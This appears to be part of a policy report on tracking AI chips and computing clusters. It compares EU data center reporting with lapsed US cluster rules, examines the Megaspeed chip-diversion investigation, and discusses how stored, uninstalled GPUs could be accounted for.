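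The label matters to an overseer because it would also give the site's name, type, operator and location, according to the European Commission's draft annexes (2026). A confidential database would thus produce a public list of who runs which data center. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) notes that each site's total electricity consumption would remain unpublished, so outsiders would learn who runs a site more easily than how large it is.

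The new rules would also let operators register data centers before they open. Under the Commission's March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), these operators would report the figures they expect after two calendar years of operation. InfoCom reports that the final text keeps this option. Early entries would help an overseer track planned growth, and InfoCom cites a forecast that EU data center capacity will rise from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW by 2030. But early registration is voluntary, and the operators of most interest to an overseer may have the least reason to do it.

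Other parts of the draft would make the database less useful for tracking computing power. The draft drops the data traffic fields because parts of the industry found them difficult to report. Those were the only fields with any bearing on how closely a site might be working with computers elsewhere. The database would automatically check for implausible entries, but the draft mentions audits only as something to consider in a review due by March 2029.

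### The American threshold in chips

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports on "large-scale computing clusters" under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. Any company that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power. Unlike the European rule, the order put the duty to report on whoever held the computers, who might be a tenant in someone else's building.

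Commerce was to write a technical definition of the clusters the rule covered. Until it did, the rule covered a cluster if its machines were all in a single data center, were connected by a network of more than 100 Gbit/s, and together had a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations per second for training AI.

An H100 can do at most about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The threshold in H100s is therefore

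$$N = \frac{10^{20}}{9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 101{,}000$$

An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so only about 50,500 would be needed to reach the threshold. The order did not specify a number format, which mattered in September 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. That cluster is about 1% below the threshold in 16-bit operations but almost twice the threshold in 8-bit operations.

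The order applied only to very large clusters. By Scher and Thiergart's estimate, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is 260 times the European threshold. The order's threshold is set in operations per second, so it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. A Blackwell chip performs roughly $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 40,000 would be enough. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in the Jakarta case come to about 6% of the threshold, so their owner would not have had to report them even if they had been in the United States.

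### BIS's proposal and the revocation

BIS proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, after a pilot survey earlier that year. The proposal kept the threshold of $10^{20}$ operations per second but raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. Companies would have had to calculate the total without sparsity, a technique that doubles a chip's advertised speed by skipping some of the numbers. The proposal also dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data center, so companies would have found it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster between sites.

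Companies would have notified BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each notice would have covered the clusters they already had and those they planned to acquire in the next six months. BIS could then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The rule also covered very large training runs, and most of the questions BIS planned to ask were about how companies trained and tested AI models and how well they protected them from theft. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

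With so few companies, BIS could have followed up every notice by telephone. Counting only the chips covered misses this advantage of a high threshold. An overseer may learn less from a registry with thousands of entries and no auditors than from 15 conversations with people who know what is in the data centers.

BIS never collected cluster reports under a final rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and his order did not include a new cluster reporting requirement.

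Some early information about large American sites is now available through the power grid. Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, sets conditions for new electricity customers of 75 MW or more, enough for about 60,000 H100s. These customers must give the utility information about their backup generators and disclose whether they are seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state. The second requirement helps planners avoid counting one project twice, a problem for any list of planned data centers. The information would be a good source for a facility registry, but it is not a registry itself, because it describes electrical load and covers factories as well as data centers.

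### What the fields would reveal

Neither system asks for the information that would let an overseer follow an individual chip.

| Item | EU database | US cluster report |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | Only if the operator volunteers it, under the 2026 rules | Large clusters planned for the next six months |
| Chip model | No | No, only total computing power |
| Serial numbers | No | No |
| Removal of chips | Only as a fall in installed power | No separate report |
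| Tenants | No | Only a tenant that held a large enough cluster |
| Sale | A sale of the building, as a new owner's name | A sale of a large enough cluster, once the buyer reported it |

The American column combines the 2023 order with BIS's proposal, which is the source of the six-month forecast. The proposal did not require companies to list their chip models, though BIS could have asked about them in its follow-up questions.

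The European form is better than a bare list of buildings at revealing when chips move, because installed IT power depends on the equipment in the rooms. If an operator moved 2,000 H100s between two registered sites, as in the Johor example, one site's figure should fall by 2.4 MW and the other's should rise by the same amount. An official who compared the two could ask the operator what had happened. The operator might answer that it scrapped old web servers at one site and bought new ones at the other, and the form has no field that would show whether that was true. Operators who can't determine their installed power may also report the maximum the building can support, in which case the move would not change either site's figure.

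The European figures leave out chips in a warehouse because nobody has installed them in a computer room. Under the US definition, boxed chips did not form a cluster until someone connected them. Chips that are installed but switched off add to the installed power in the European figures but use no energy, and operators report both numbers. Equipment rated at 6 MW would use about 53 GWh if it ran at full power all year, so if the operator reports 5 GWh, much of the equipment is probably idle. Ordinary servers also spend much of their time well below their rated power, so only a large gap would justify a question.

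If a cluster's chips are spread across several sites, each European site files its own report, and no field in the reports links them. The American order had a similar gap because it covered only clusters at a single site.

The European database misses most changes of owner and user. The regulation defines a colocation customer as someone who owns and manages servers in another company's data center, and a co-hosting customer as someone who runs applications on the operator's machines. These are close to what this report calls the tenant and the user. But the form has no field for either customer's name, and colocation operators may collect their customers' figures anonymously. If a tenant sold 1,000 chips to another tenant in the same hall, the next report would look the same as the last one. An overseer would have to ask the operator, whose name and contact details are on file.

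### A cluster that comes and goes between reports

How much a registry reveals also depends on when operators must report. Equipment installed on 1 January 2026 doesn't have to appear in a report until the one due on 15 May 2027, more than 16 months later. That delay may be acceptable for energy statistics, but a computing cluster can do a lot in less time.

A tenant could bring 5,000 H100s, which need about 6 MW, into a data center that normally has 10 MW of equipment on 1 June 2026 and take them away on 30 November. The data center's report for 2025 would be due two weeks before the chips arrived, and its report for 2026 would be due five and a half months after they left.

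Under the regulation, the chips' temporary stay shows up in only some fields of the 2026 report. Server capacity covers only the equipment in place on 31 December, so it omits these chips. The operator reports installed power as a weighted average over the year, so 6 MW for 183 days raises the site's entry by about 3 MW, from 10 MW to 13 MW. If the chips ran at full power, they also added about 26 GWh to the energy total.

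The cluster raises the average, but the average doesn't show how large the cluster was or when it was there. Three megawatts of ordinary servers that stayed all year would add the same amount, as would 12 MW of chips that stayed for three months. An official who noticed the increase could ask about it, but by then the chips might be in another country.

At 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, 5,000 H100s would complete about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations in the six months from June through November. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer would separately have to notify the Commission about such a model, but the data center report would arrive too late to check that notice.

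More frequent snapshots would catch more visits. If a cluster stays for a time $L$, the registry takes a snapshot every $T$ days, and the arrival date has nothing to do with the reporting date, the chance that at least one snapshot includes the cluster is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{L}{T}\right)$$

A six-month stay has about a 50% chance of appearing in an annual snapshot and is certain to appear in a quarterly one. For a 45-day stay, the chances are 12% and 50%. These odds are optimistic if someone is deliberately concealing a stay, because the reporting dates are public. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues handles this better because it requires advance notice of transfers, so even short stays are reported, provided that someone files the notice.

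BIS's proposal would not have required a company to report a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which is only 5% of the American threshold. If a cluster planned for 1 June 2026 had been large enough to meet the threshold, the company would have had to include it in the notice due on 15 January, which covered plans up to mid-July. That is 16 months before the European report on the same cluster.

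## Megaspeed: data centers on paper and chips in question

When a registry is slow, an overseer can still send someone to look at the chips. Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centers where it rents space in Malaysia and Indonesia. US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China, which Megaspeed denies. People have gone to look at the chips several times, including on visits by Nvidia and the Malaysian government, but two and a half years after the first large deliveries, nobody has published a count that covers every chip.

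### Purchases and first visits

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, began receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips in the summer of 2024. In an investigation reprinted in ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), The New York Times used trade records to trace nearly $2 billion of these chips, about half shipped in the first three months and the rest over the next nine. Most of the chips came from Aivres, the server builder that also supplied the racks in the Jakarta case.

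Bloomberg reported a much higher total in December 2025. Using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, it counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware with 136,000 GPUs between Megaspeed's launch and November 2025, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a second-hand summary. More than half were Blackwell chips. C4ADS (2026) also gives $4.6 billion but takes it from press reports, so its figure is not an independent count.

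The Times and Bloomberg accounts are also hard to reconcile on timing. The Times found about $1 billion arriving in the nine months to mid-2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia, which President Trump scrapped, was due to start. The missing chips may have gone to Indonesia, or the Times' data may have had gaps. A chip registry would have given investigators a single total to start from.

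The US inquiry began in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. These dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarizes.

In October 2025, four months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, an Nvidia spokesman told the Times that employees had visited that week, "found no evidence of diversion" and confirmed that Megaspeed was "running a small commercial cloud". At about $34,000 per GPU, a price derived from Bloomberg's figures, $2 billion would buy nearly 60,000 GPUs, which need around 70 MW to run. A cloud that size would not be small. If the spokesman's description was accurate, most of the chips were not running at the sites Nvidia had visited.

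Bloomberg reported that, according to inventory details given to US officials, Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips in Megaspeed's data centers. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number outstanding. Nvidia said in November that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be", and in December that it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again.

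Megaspeed called the Bloomberg article misleading and did not rule out suing. It said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites in the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*.

Deliveries continued after Nvidia stopped selling. The corporate data firm Sayari has a record of Nvidia GPU baseboards, the circuit boards that hold a server's GPUs, reaching Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025, according to The Business Times' *马来西亚否认已为Megaspeed开脱，正在调查芯片非法再出口问题*. The delivery may have an innocent explanation, since Nvidia sells mostly through other companies and could have sold the boards to one of them before June. A chip registry with an entry for every resale would show who sold the boards and when.

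### The inquiries of 2026

Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks but no GPUs, a senior Indonesian official told The Straits Times on condition of anonymity (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The racks looked as if nobody had unpacked them. The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believe much of it then went to China.

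The empty racks suggest only that nobody had installed GPUs at that site. The chips could have been in a warehouse or in Malaysia, where the Times found nearly $2 billion worth of deliveries. The claim about China comes from one unnamed official, and the head of the Indonesian police's international relations division declined to comment.

On 10 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. But three days later his ministry announced that it was working with customs to find out whether any of the chips had left the country. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that he had seen no indication that they had.

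Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed and six individuals. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that the police want to know whether servers that companies under investigation exported through Singapore to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. Singapore also said it received only limited information or help from the United States during its 2025 inquiry. An investigator following a shipment from seller to data center needed Nvidia's sales records from the United States, the transit declarations from Singapore and the import data from Malaysia.

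On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a license to buy controlled US goods, which officials will refuse by default. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote BIS's reason, a "significant risk" of the firms "being or becoming involved in" diversion. BIS can make that judgment without proof that a chip was diverted. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed when it was listed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Alibaba, which owns one of the other listed firms, called the listing "erroneous".

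Megaspeed says it complies with US export rules. On 12 November it announced that it had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Megaspeed did not disclose how many GPUs it owns, which models they are or what BIS had inspected.

In a new account of Nvidia's own checks, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments. Data centers often keep computers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up, and Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia's staff to see every box. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports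 that Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still looking into it.

If the dates are right, the blocked inspections came before the October 2025 visit, and Megaspeed may have been more open by the time of that visit. Even so, Nvidia has weakened its claim about the chips. In November 2025 it said that they were in the right place, but a year later it said only that it had no proof they were not.

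It is also unclear who at Nvidia was in charge of export compliance. Representative Gregory Meeks told reporters that Huang had named Teter and that Teter had said it wasn't him, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). CSET wanted to close this kind of gap by making one entity responsible for every chip's intended location. Nvidia has since set up a committee to oversee export controls.

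### The case of the 917 servers

Singapore is prosecuting a separate case about 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware. Prosecutors allege that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, bought the servers from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. They say the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by the seller. In November 2026 they brought 41 charges against a man who held senior posts at both buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

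The case now involves five people and six companies. Four of the companies, including Aperia International, face charges of making false claims when they bought servers. The charges are unproven, and investigators have not found that the servers reached China.

A facility registry would contain information about these sales only if the servers ended up in a listed data center. A chip registry with honest entries would have recorded a change of owner after each of the 41 transactions. After the first transaction, nine months before the last, an official could have asked the buyer where the servers would run.

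In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to export to China about $510 million in servers containing restricted Nvidia products, according to a letter from Senator Warren of the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

### What Malaysia's export permit records

Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one from the trade ministry, under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, to export, re-export, transship or transit high-performance US AI chips. Giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offense under a separate law, as The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* explains. A few months before the permit rule took effect, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to make sure they did not "suddenly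 move to another ship", as the trade minister put it in an interview that Fortune (2025) summarizes.

The ministry's permit records cover only the exports that companies asked to make. They omit chips that left before July 2025 and chips that someone took out without asking. By Bloomberg's account, most of Megaspeed's Blackwell chips had arrived by about June 2025, so an owner in Malaysia could have sent chips abroad before Malaysia required a permit. No public evidence shows that Megaspeed did. For that period, investigators have to rely on ordinary customs declarations, which may be why the ministry turned to the customs department.

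If the ministry finds no export permit application from Speedmatrix in its files, the chips may still be in Malaysia, or they may have left before the permit rule existed or afterward in breach of it. The files would look the same in all three cases, so the prime minister's remark that he had seen no indication of chips leaving is only weak evidence that they stayed. Someone has to count the chips to tell the cases apart.

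Importers file customs declarations when chips arrive, and the newspapers' totals come from this kind of data. But a declaration describes a shipment and does little to help anyone recognize a particular chip a year later. Billing records are a worse guide to location. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but the chips it shipped there brought in less than 1% of its revenue, according to a Singaporean official's statement cited in another Fortune (2025) report.

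Malaysia could fill much of this gap with an import permit. The ministry could ask each applicant for the chips' serial numbers and the data center where they would run. These would be the first entries in a chip registry, and the existing export permit could supply the last ones.

### Why a visit does not account for a purchase

Megaspeed cited inspection visits by Malaysia's trade ministry as confirmation that it had done nothing wrong. The ministry replied that the visits were part of its regular monitoring of data centers and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared".

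The ministry has the better of this argument. Inspectors who walk through a data center start from the chips in front of them. They can check that each one is genuine and belongs to the tenant, and every chip may pass while half of the tenant's purchases are somewhere else. To account for a whole purchase, they need to know how many chips should exist and where else to look. The calculation is simple:

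$$U = I - D - C$$

Here $I$ is the number of chips imported, $D$ the number that left with a record (exports, returns and scrap), and $C$ the number counted on one day in every data center and warehouse. $U$ is the number that nobody can explain. For Megaspeed's Blackwell chips, the public figures are these:

| Entry | Number of Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| Imported by November 2025 | More than 68,000, if Bloomberg's "more than half" refers to chips rather than value |
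| Recorded departures | Not published |
| Seen in data centers | A few thousand |
| Seen in warehouses | Not published |
| Unexplained | Impossible to calculate |

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Bloomberg found tens of thousands fewer chips in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers than the company had imported. That gap is the first row minus the third. The number of smuggled chips could be anywhere from zero to roughly the size of the gap, depending on how many chips are in the warehouses. If Nvidia has identified "substantially" all of the products, as it stated, the number is near zero. Publishing the warehouse count would have been the easiest way to settle the matter, but Nvidia declined even to say whether it matched.

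Counting all 136,000 GPUs would take a lot of work, especially if many are still in boxes. An inspector with a list of the serial numbers sold to Megaspeed could start with a random sample. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that 60,000 of the chips had gone. Each number drawn from the list would then have a 44% chance of belonging to a missing chip, and an inspector who asked to see four chips would have about a 90% chance ($1 - 0.56^4$) of asking for at least one that Megaspeed couldn't produce. As before, if only 1% were missing, it would take 229 draws to have the same chance.

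The inspector must choose which chips to check from the sales list, because any four chips chosen from the data center floor would be present, however many others were missing. The companies that built and sold the servers would have to supply the serial numbers, since a list from Megaspeed could be incomplete.

If Megaspeed failed to produce a chip, that would not prove diversion either, since the chip might be in a mislabeled box or on its way back to the manufacturer for repair. But the overseer would then have a question about a particular chip rather than a general suspicion, and could reasonably expect the last recorded owner to answer it.

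### What other records would have shown, and when

Counting the chips requires knowing which data centers to check, but the ones Nvidia described to Washington differed from those in Megaspeed's own public account, according to Bloomberg. A register of data centers and their tenants would have given investigators one official list to compare with both accounts. The European form would not have helped, because it leaves out tenants.

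A register that listed tenants might still have missed some premises if it had copied its entries from landlords' lists. When reporters for The Straits Times went to the Indonesian subsidiary's listed address in Jakarta, they did not find the company on the building's tenant list. A receptionist said it worked out of another company's office, and an employee there said it also rented space in an industrial estate outside the city.

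If the register had also recorded how much power each tenant rented, it could have revealed a problem earlier than any visit. At 1.2 kW each, 136,000 GPUs need about 163 MW, roughly 12% of the 1.4 GW of data center capacity that The Straits Times reports for all of Malaysia. An official who saw the import figures in mid-2025 could have checked within a day whether Megaspeed had rented close to that much. If it had rented 40 MW, at most about 33,000 of the chips could have been running at once, and the official would have known to ask about the other 103,000.

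Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US officials eventually made such a comparison and noticed a mismatch between the chips Megaspeed imported and the data center capacity it had disclosed. They had to rely on what the company chose to disclose. An official register would have given them a better figure for capacity, but it could not have shown whether the surplus chips were in a warehouse in Johor or in another country.

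Inspectors counting chips at one site in October 2025 would have found what Nvidia found, a working cloud of modest size. Counting at other sites on other days could include the same chips twice if the owner moved them between visits for any reason. Recording serial numbers would let the inspectors remove the duplicates, but they would still know only where each chip was on the day they saw it.

Inspectors can avoid this problem and get a true value for $C$ by counting the chips in every data center and warehouse on the same day. A full count in July 2025, when Malaysia's permit rule began, would also have given them a baseline. Every chip that left the country after that should have had a permit, and inspectors could have checked this against the next full count.

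Megaspeed's census could come close to a full count if it covers all of the company's premises and the lawyers match serial numbers against the sellers' records. But Megaspeed is paying for the census while under investigation, so outsiders will want to see the list as well as the conclusion. A count at the end of 2026 also can't show where a chip was in 2025. A complete match would still be strong evidence against large-scale diversion, and much stronger than another statement that inspectors had found nothing wrong.

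*Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry plans to advise data center operators not to host the blacklisted companies or lease them space. If the operators follow this advice, Speedmatrix will have to move its servers while officials in three countries are trying to locate them. The count is somewhat urgent because counting the servers before the move would be easier than tracing them afterward.

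A regular signal from each chip would have given investigators a history of that chip, which none of the counts could provide. If a chip had once been running, its last valid reply would show roughly when it stopped responding, and investigators could compare that date with shipping records. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was not generally available until May 2026, so it can't provide this history for 2025.

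Chips still in boxes would have sent no replies. In the first weeks this would have meant little, since Huang says customers often leave equipment packed for months. But suppose a rule had required an explanation for any chip that had not replied within 90 days of delivery. Chips that arrived by 15 May 2025 would have reached that limit by mid-August, two months before Nvidia described the small commercial cloud and four months before Bloomberg published its figures. Megaspeed could have answered that the chips were in storage, and an inspector would then have had to go to the warehouse and open the boxes.

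## Chips in storage or waiting for power

Unused chips in storage can have an ordinary explanation, such as a shortage of data center buildings with power. On the BG2 podcast in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was asked about a possible surplus of computing power in the next two to three years. He said electricity was the bigger problem and that a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. He said he already had this problem because he lacked "warm shells", which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains are data center buildings with power and other infrastructure but no computers. He did not say how many chips were affected.

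### Amazon's early deliveries

In October 2026 Business Insider described internal emails from August in which Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), expected to receive $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 server racks that month. AWS expected another $3 billion worth a month for the foreseeable future, according to one email described in Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026). Some data centers had floor space for more racks but no power to run them, so finished racks were waiting in warehouses.

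Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* explains that AWS used to take ownership of racks once they reached a data center. A new procedure called Early Rack Receipt lets it take ownership before the site is ready. Amazon denied that it lacked an overall plan for installing the racks. In IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, a spokesperson calls it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where it will run, and says that Amazon has systems for tracking it.

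A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and can need up to 142 kW. Reported prices run from about $3 million to $4 million a rack, so $5 billion buys roughly 1,250 to 1,700 racks, or 90,000 to 120,000 GPUs. Running them all would take about 180 to 240 MW. But these racks are expected deliveries, and Báo Mới points out that there is no public figure for how many racks are in storage or how long they wait.

Buying early makes sense when chips are scarce. New orders for B300 chips take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, citing supply-chain sources. A company that ordered only after the power came on could have an empty building for nine months. But buying too early can leave a company with what the industry calls "dark GPUs", chips it has bought but cannot switch on or fully use (Singh, 2026, *Explained*).

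### How large the backlog might be

Ed Zitron, an analyst and critic of the AI boom, has published the most dramatic estimate of idle hardware. Xataka's *Tras gastar cientos de miles de millones de dólares en tarjetas* reports his calculation that Nvidia and Broadcom have sold more than $560 billion of AI chips and equipment since the start of 2023, and that half of it is uninstalled or has no power. He puts Microsoft's share of the idle hardware at $50 billion to $100 billion. Zitron based his estimates on the companies' accounts, which don't record whether chips are installed or powered.

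Data from Epoch AI suggest that half is too high. Its cost model puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $560 billion would buy enough hardware for about 21.5 GW. If half were idle, less than 11 GW would be running worldwide. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 99 sites with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW, and Epoch AI knows it has missed many others. The comparison is rough, because some of those sites run Amazon's own chips and some of the capacity may be waiting for hardware. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis makes a related complaint about forecasts of construction delays. It accepts that delays and cancellations are happening but says that other analysts misread announcements and building schedules.

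Some chips would be waiting for installation even if electricity were plentiful. When Epoch AI estimates which chips a new data center holds, it assumes they were sold one quarter earlier. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data puts Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware and related products at about $264 billion between February 2022 and October 2025, with an average of $37 billion in each of the last three quarters. With a one-quarter lag, about 14% of these sales would have been waiting for installation at the end of that period.

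### Chips sold and chips located

Epoch AI has also compared the world's chip sales with the data centers it can identify. The *Methodology* for its data center database estimates that those sites held 45% of the world's deployed AI computing power on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. In September the estimate was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

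Epoch AI estimates a company's total chip sales mostly by dividing its revenue from AI chips by an estimated price per chip. The top of the resulting range is about twice the bottom. The estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which imply that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15% fewer.

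For the sites, Epoch AI studies satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements. When nobody has disclosed the number of chips, it can count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat the equipment produces, and therefore how much power the computers can use. It then estimates the number of chips:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{overhead}}$$

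The overhead factor accounts for the rest of the server and other IT equipment, and is about 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 racks. At that overhead, a site with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1 kW each. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

The estimate leaves 55% of the computing power unlocated, or between 22% and 70% if the confidence interval is right. Most of this gap is probably due to what Epoch AI counts and leaves out. Epoch AI says it misses many sites below 100 MW, and it leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, also from Epoch AI, aims to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on, and it does not subtract retired chips.

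The gap also includes smuggled chips, but the comparison can't show how many. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power draw of all the chips it tracked at over 10 GW. If both figures count only the chips' own power, the smuggled hardware would be around 15% of that total, and a smaller share now that the total has grown. The confidence interval for located chips is 48 percentage points wide, which is too wide to detect smuggling even on that scale.

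Finding every data center would not show how many chips are in storage, because Epoch AI often infers how many chips a data center has from its cooling. This method would count an empty finished hall as full, even if its chips were still in a warehouse. To measure storage, an overseer needs serial numbers from both the seller and whoever holds the chips.

### Why a warehouse is hard to check

A chip without power can't answer a ping and adds nothing to an electricity bill. Most definitions of a data center, including the European one, also exclude warehouses. Satellite images are little help, because Epoch AI tells AI data centers apart from warehouses by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, and a building full of boxed chips needs none of these. The building needn't be large. A rack takes up less than a square meter of floor, and all the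 racks in Amazon's expected August delivery would fit into 1,700 square meters, not counting aisles.

That leaves sale records, custody records (which show who physically holds a chip) and physical counts. Scher and Thiergart recommend locating chips early, for example by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under observation. For stored chips, that could mean a camera at the warehouse door, but the regulator would need to know which warehouse holds them.

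An inspector who counts boxed chips has to rely mostly on labels. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants moved identification labels to mislead auditors, according to Tom's Hardware. A signed reply from the chip would be better evidence, but the chip must be switched on to send one, and an ordinary warehouse can't run a liquid-cooled rack that needs 142 kW. The inspector could instead pick a few racks at random and have the owner test them at a data center.

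### In transit, waiting, spare or missing

A silent chip may be on a truck, in a warehouse until its site has power, on a shelf as a spare, or gone. It looks the same in each case to anyone who relies on pings or electricity data. Different documents and checks separate the four:

| State | Document | Check |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | Shipping and customs papers with serial numbers and an arrival date | The recipient's signed receipt |
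| Awaiting installation | A warehouse receipt and a plan that names the data center | A count at the warehouse, and the utility's date for supplying power |
| Held as a spare | The owner's spare-parts ledger | A count of the shelf, and repair records that show the owner uses the stock |
| Missing | A sale or custody record with no later entry | The last recorded holder cannot produce the chip or show who took it |

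The first three explanations can account for only a limited time or number of chips. A shipment has an arrival date, and a plan for installation should have a date for the power connection, which the overseer can check with the utility. Spares should be a modest fraction of the chips in use. An owner with 1,000 working GPUs and 5,000 "spares" probably has another plan for the spares. An overseer should call a chip missing only after ruling out these explanations, and even then the cause could be theft or bad bookkeeping rather than diversion.

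A chip that has never replied since delivery is probably still in its box. One that replied for months and then stopped is more worth investigating, because it was working at a known place. If every chip in a building stops at once, the likely cause is a power cut or a lost connection, which the operator can confirm by phone. Chips that stop one at a time have probably failed. If 5% of a fleet of 100,000 fails each year, about 14 will stop replying on an average day. If several hundred neighboring chips stop over a weekend while the rest of the hall keeps replying, someone may have removed their racks, and the overseer should ask the last recorded owner for a repair record, a storage receipt or a notice of transfer. If none of these exists, the overseer should visit the site.

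### How stock becomes a cluster

Stored chips matter to an overseer because their owner has already acquired them, the step that export controls can most easily block. The owner then needs only to supply power, cooling and a network. If AWS connected 100,000 of its new GPUs, the cluster would be 2.5 times the reporting threshold in the lapsed US rule. At 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, those chips could complete $10^{25}$ operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, in about 28 hours.

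Preparing a building takes much longer than delivering chips from a warehouse. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical construction times of 12 to 18 months. Cooling units and substations are visible from above for part of that time, so an overseer has some warning that a site will soon be able to run a cluster. A record of stored chips would also show how large the cluster could be on its first day. Without that record, an overseer who sees a powered but empty hall might wrongly assume that the owner must still wait most of a year for chips.

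### Declaring storage or explaining silence

One remedy is to make owners declare their storage sites and the serial numbers of the chips in each, which would extend a facility registry to warehouses. The paperwork should be cheap for a company like Amazon, which says it already tracks its hardware, though smaller resellers might have to set up a system. Inspections would cost more. Checking a few hundred chips picked at random from the list would again be enough to notice a 1% loss, but inspectors would have to find the box for each one and check its contents. The regulator would also have to keep the list secret, since thieves could use it.

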